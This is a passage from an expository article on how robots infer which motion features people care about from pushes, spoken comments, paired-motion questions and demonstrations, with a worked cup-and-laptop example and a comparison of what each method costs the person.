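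Words can also change which features the robot considers. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a language model that can add, broaden or remove features after a person comments. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics and removes an irrelevant feature for a bowl.

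Removing irrelevant features should make pushes easier to interpret, because fewer features can then accidentally change more than the intended one. However, the robot in that work learns its feature weights from demonstrations, so this benefit is untested for pushes. If the language model removes a feature the person cares about, the robot cannot learn that feature's weight from later pushes.

### Asking which feature mattered

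The robot can also ask people which features they care about. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people compared pairs of motions by a simulated car and said which features mattered to their choice. The added questions led to better results in the same number of rounds, and participants accepted the extra work. The questions must be about features that people can understand.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and then shows two motions that differ in that feature. The person only has to choose one. The robot starts from earlier demonstrations and keeps what they taught it clearly, but treats the weights on poorly taught features as unknown. In simulation, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, choosing better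 questions and telling people what to focus on each improved the learned weights significantly, and each made the other more effective.

A similar question could correct the robot's error in the cup example. After the clumsy push, the robot's weights are 0.4 for closeness to the table and 0.3 for keeping the cup upright, so it plans the lowest path, which tilts the cup. It could ask the person to choose between this path and the low, level one. The paths' feature totals, in the same order, are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0), so a person who chooses the level path must value uprightness at least 0.8 times as much as closeness to the table. With a table weight of 0.4, the cup weight must be at least 0.32, so 0.3 is too low.

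That answer would prevent the spill, but it would not show that the cup weight should be 0.5. The robot would learn even less from a choice between two motions that differed only in tilt, because the person would choose the level cup and the robot already gives uprightness a positive weight.

### Showing what the robot has learned

A robot could instead show its new plan and let the person object. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), the robot chooses questions that also reveal what it has learned so far. In a user study, this improved people's perception of the robot.

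But a motion doesn't always reveal why the robot chose it. In the cup example, weights of (0.4, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5) both produce the tilted path. The first pair gives too little weight to uprightness and the second gives too much to height, but the person can't tell which pair the robot is using by watching it move.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* had twelve participants give new demonstrations after the robot showed them its learned motion, named the feature it was unsure about, or gave no guidance. People who saw the motion often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn. When the robot named the feature, most reported focusing on it.

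On a scale where the worst and best motions are 1 apart, the new demonstrations raised the robot's score by 0.021 when it had named the feature, but lowered it by 0.016 when it had shown its motion and by 0.018 without guidance. But naming a feature gave the robot an advantage, because it could then treat the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. When the researchers treated the demonstrations from all three conditions this way, the differences were no longer significant.

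Naming a feature may therefore help largely because it determines what the robot learns from the person's next movement. One-at-a-time learning restricts the update in a similar way, but the robot has to guess the feature from the push. In this study the robot always named the right feature, which a robot in real use would not always do. People reported a similar workload in all three conditions. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred seeing the motion, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked seeing the motion said it gave them something concrete to fix.

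### What the extra evidence costs

No study has compared all these methods, but they ask very different amounts of the person.

| Evidence | Extra demand on the person | Doubt it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the push | None | Which goal they want |
| Pattern of the push | None | Which of five requests they are making |
| Spoken comment | A few words, then a wait of about three to six seconds | Which features they mean, and roughly how much to change them |
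| Choice between two motions | Watching both and choosing | How they value the features that differ |
| Demonstration of a named feature | Guiding the arm for about 17 seconds each time | How the robot should handle that feature |
| Scene edit | Watching a replay and moving an object | Which object matters |

Answering one question takes a person little effort, but answering one after every push is a burden. In the earlier case, a push changes closeness to the table by 0.4, and accidental changes to uprightness have a standard deviation of 0.2. One-at-a-time learning picks the wrong feature after 4.6 percent of these pushes, so a robot that always asked would ask about 22 questions for each wrong pick it prevented.

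The robot could ask only when the two changes are close in size. If it asked whenever the smaller change was at least half the larger, it would ask after 32 percent of pushes and catch nearly every wrong pick, with about seven questions for each one it caught. Raising the threshold to three-quarters would reduce the questions to 13 percent of pushes and catch 83 percent of the wrong picks, with about three questions for each.

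This test misses accidental changes that are much larger than the intended one. If a person means to lower the cup by 0.1 but accidentally tilts it by 0.4, the robot confidently picks the tilt and doesn't ask. But it would ask about the laptop and the cup beside it, because the distances to them change by similar amounts, and more pushes in the same direction would never show which one the person meant.
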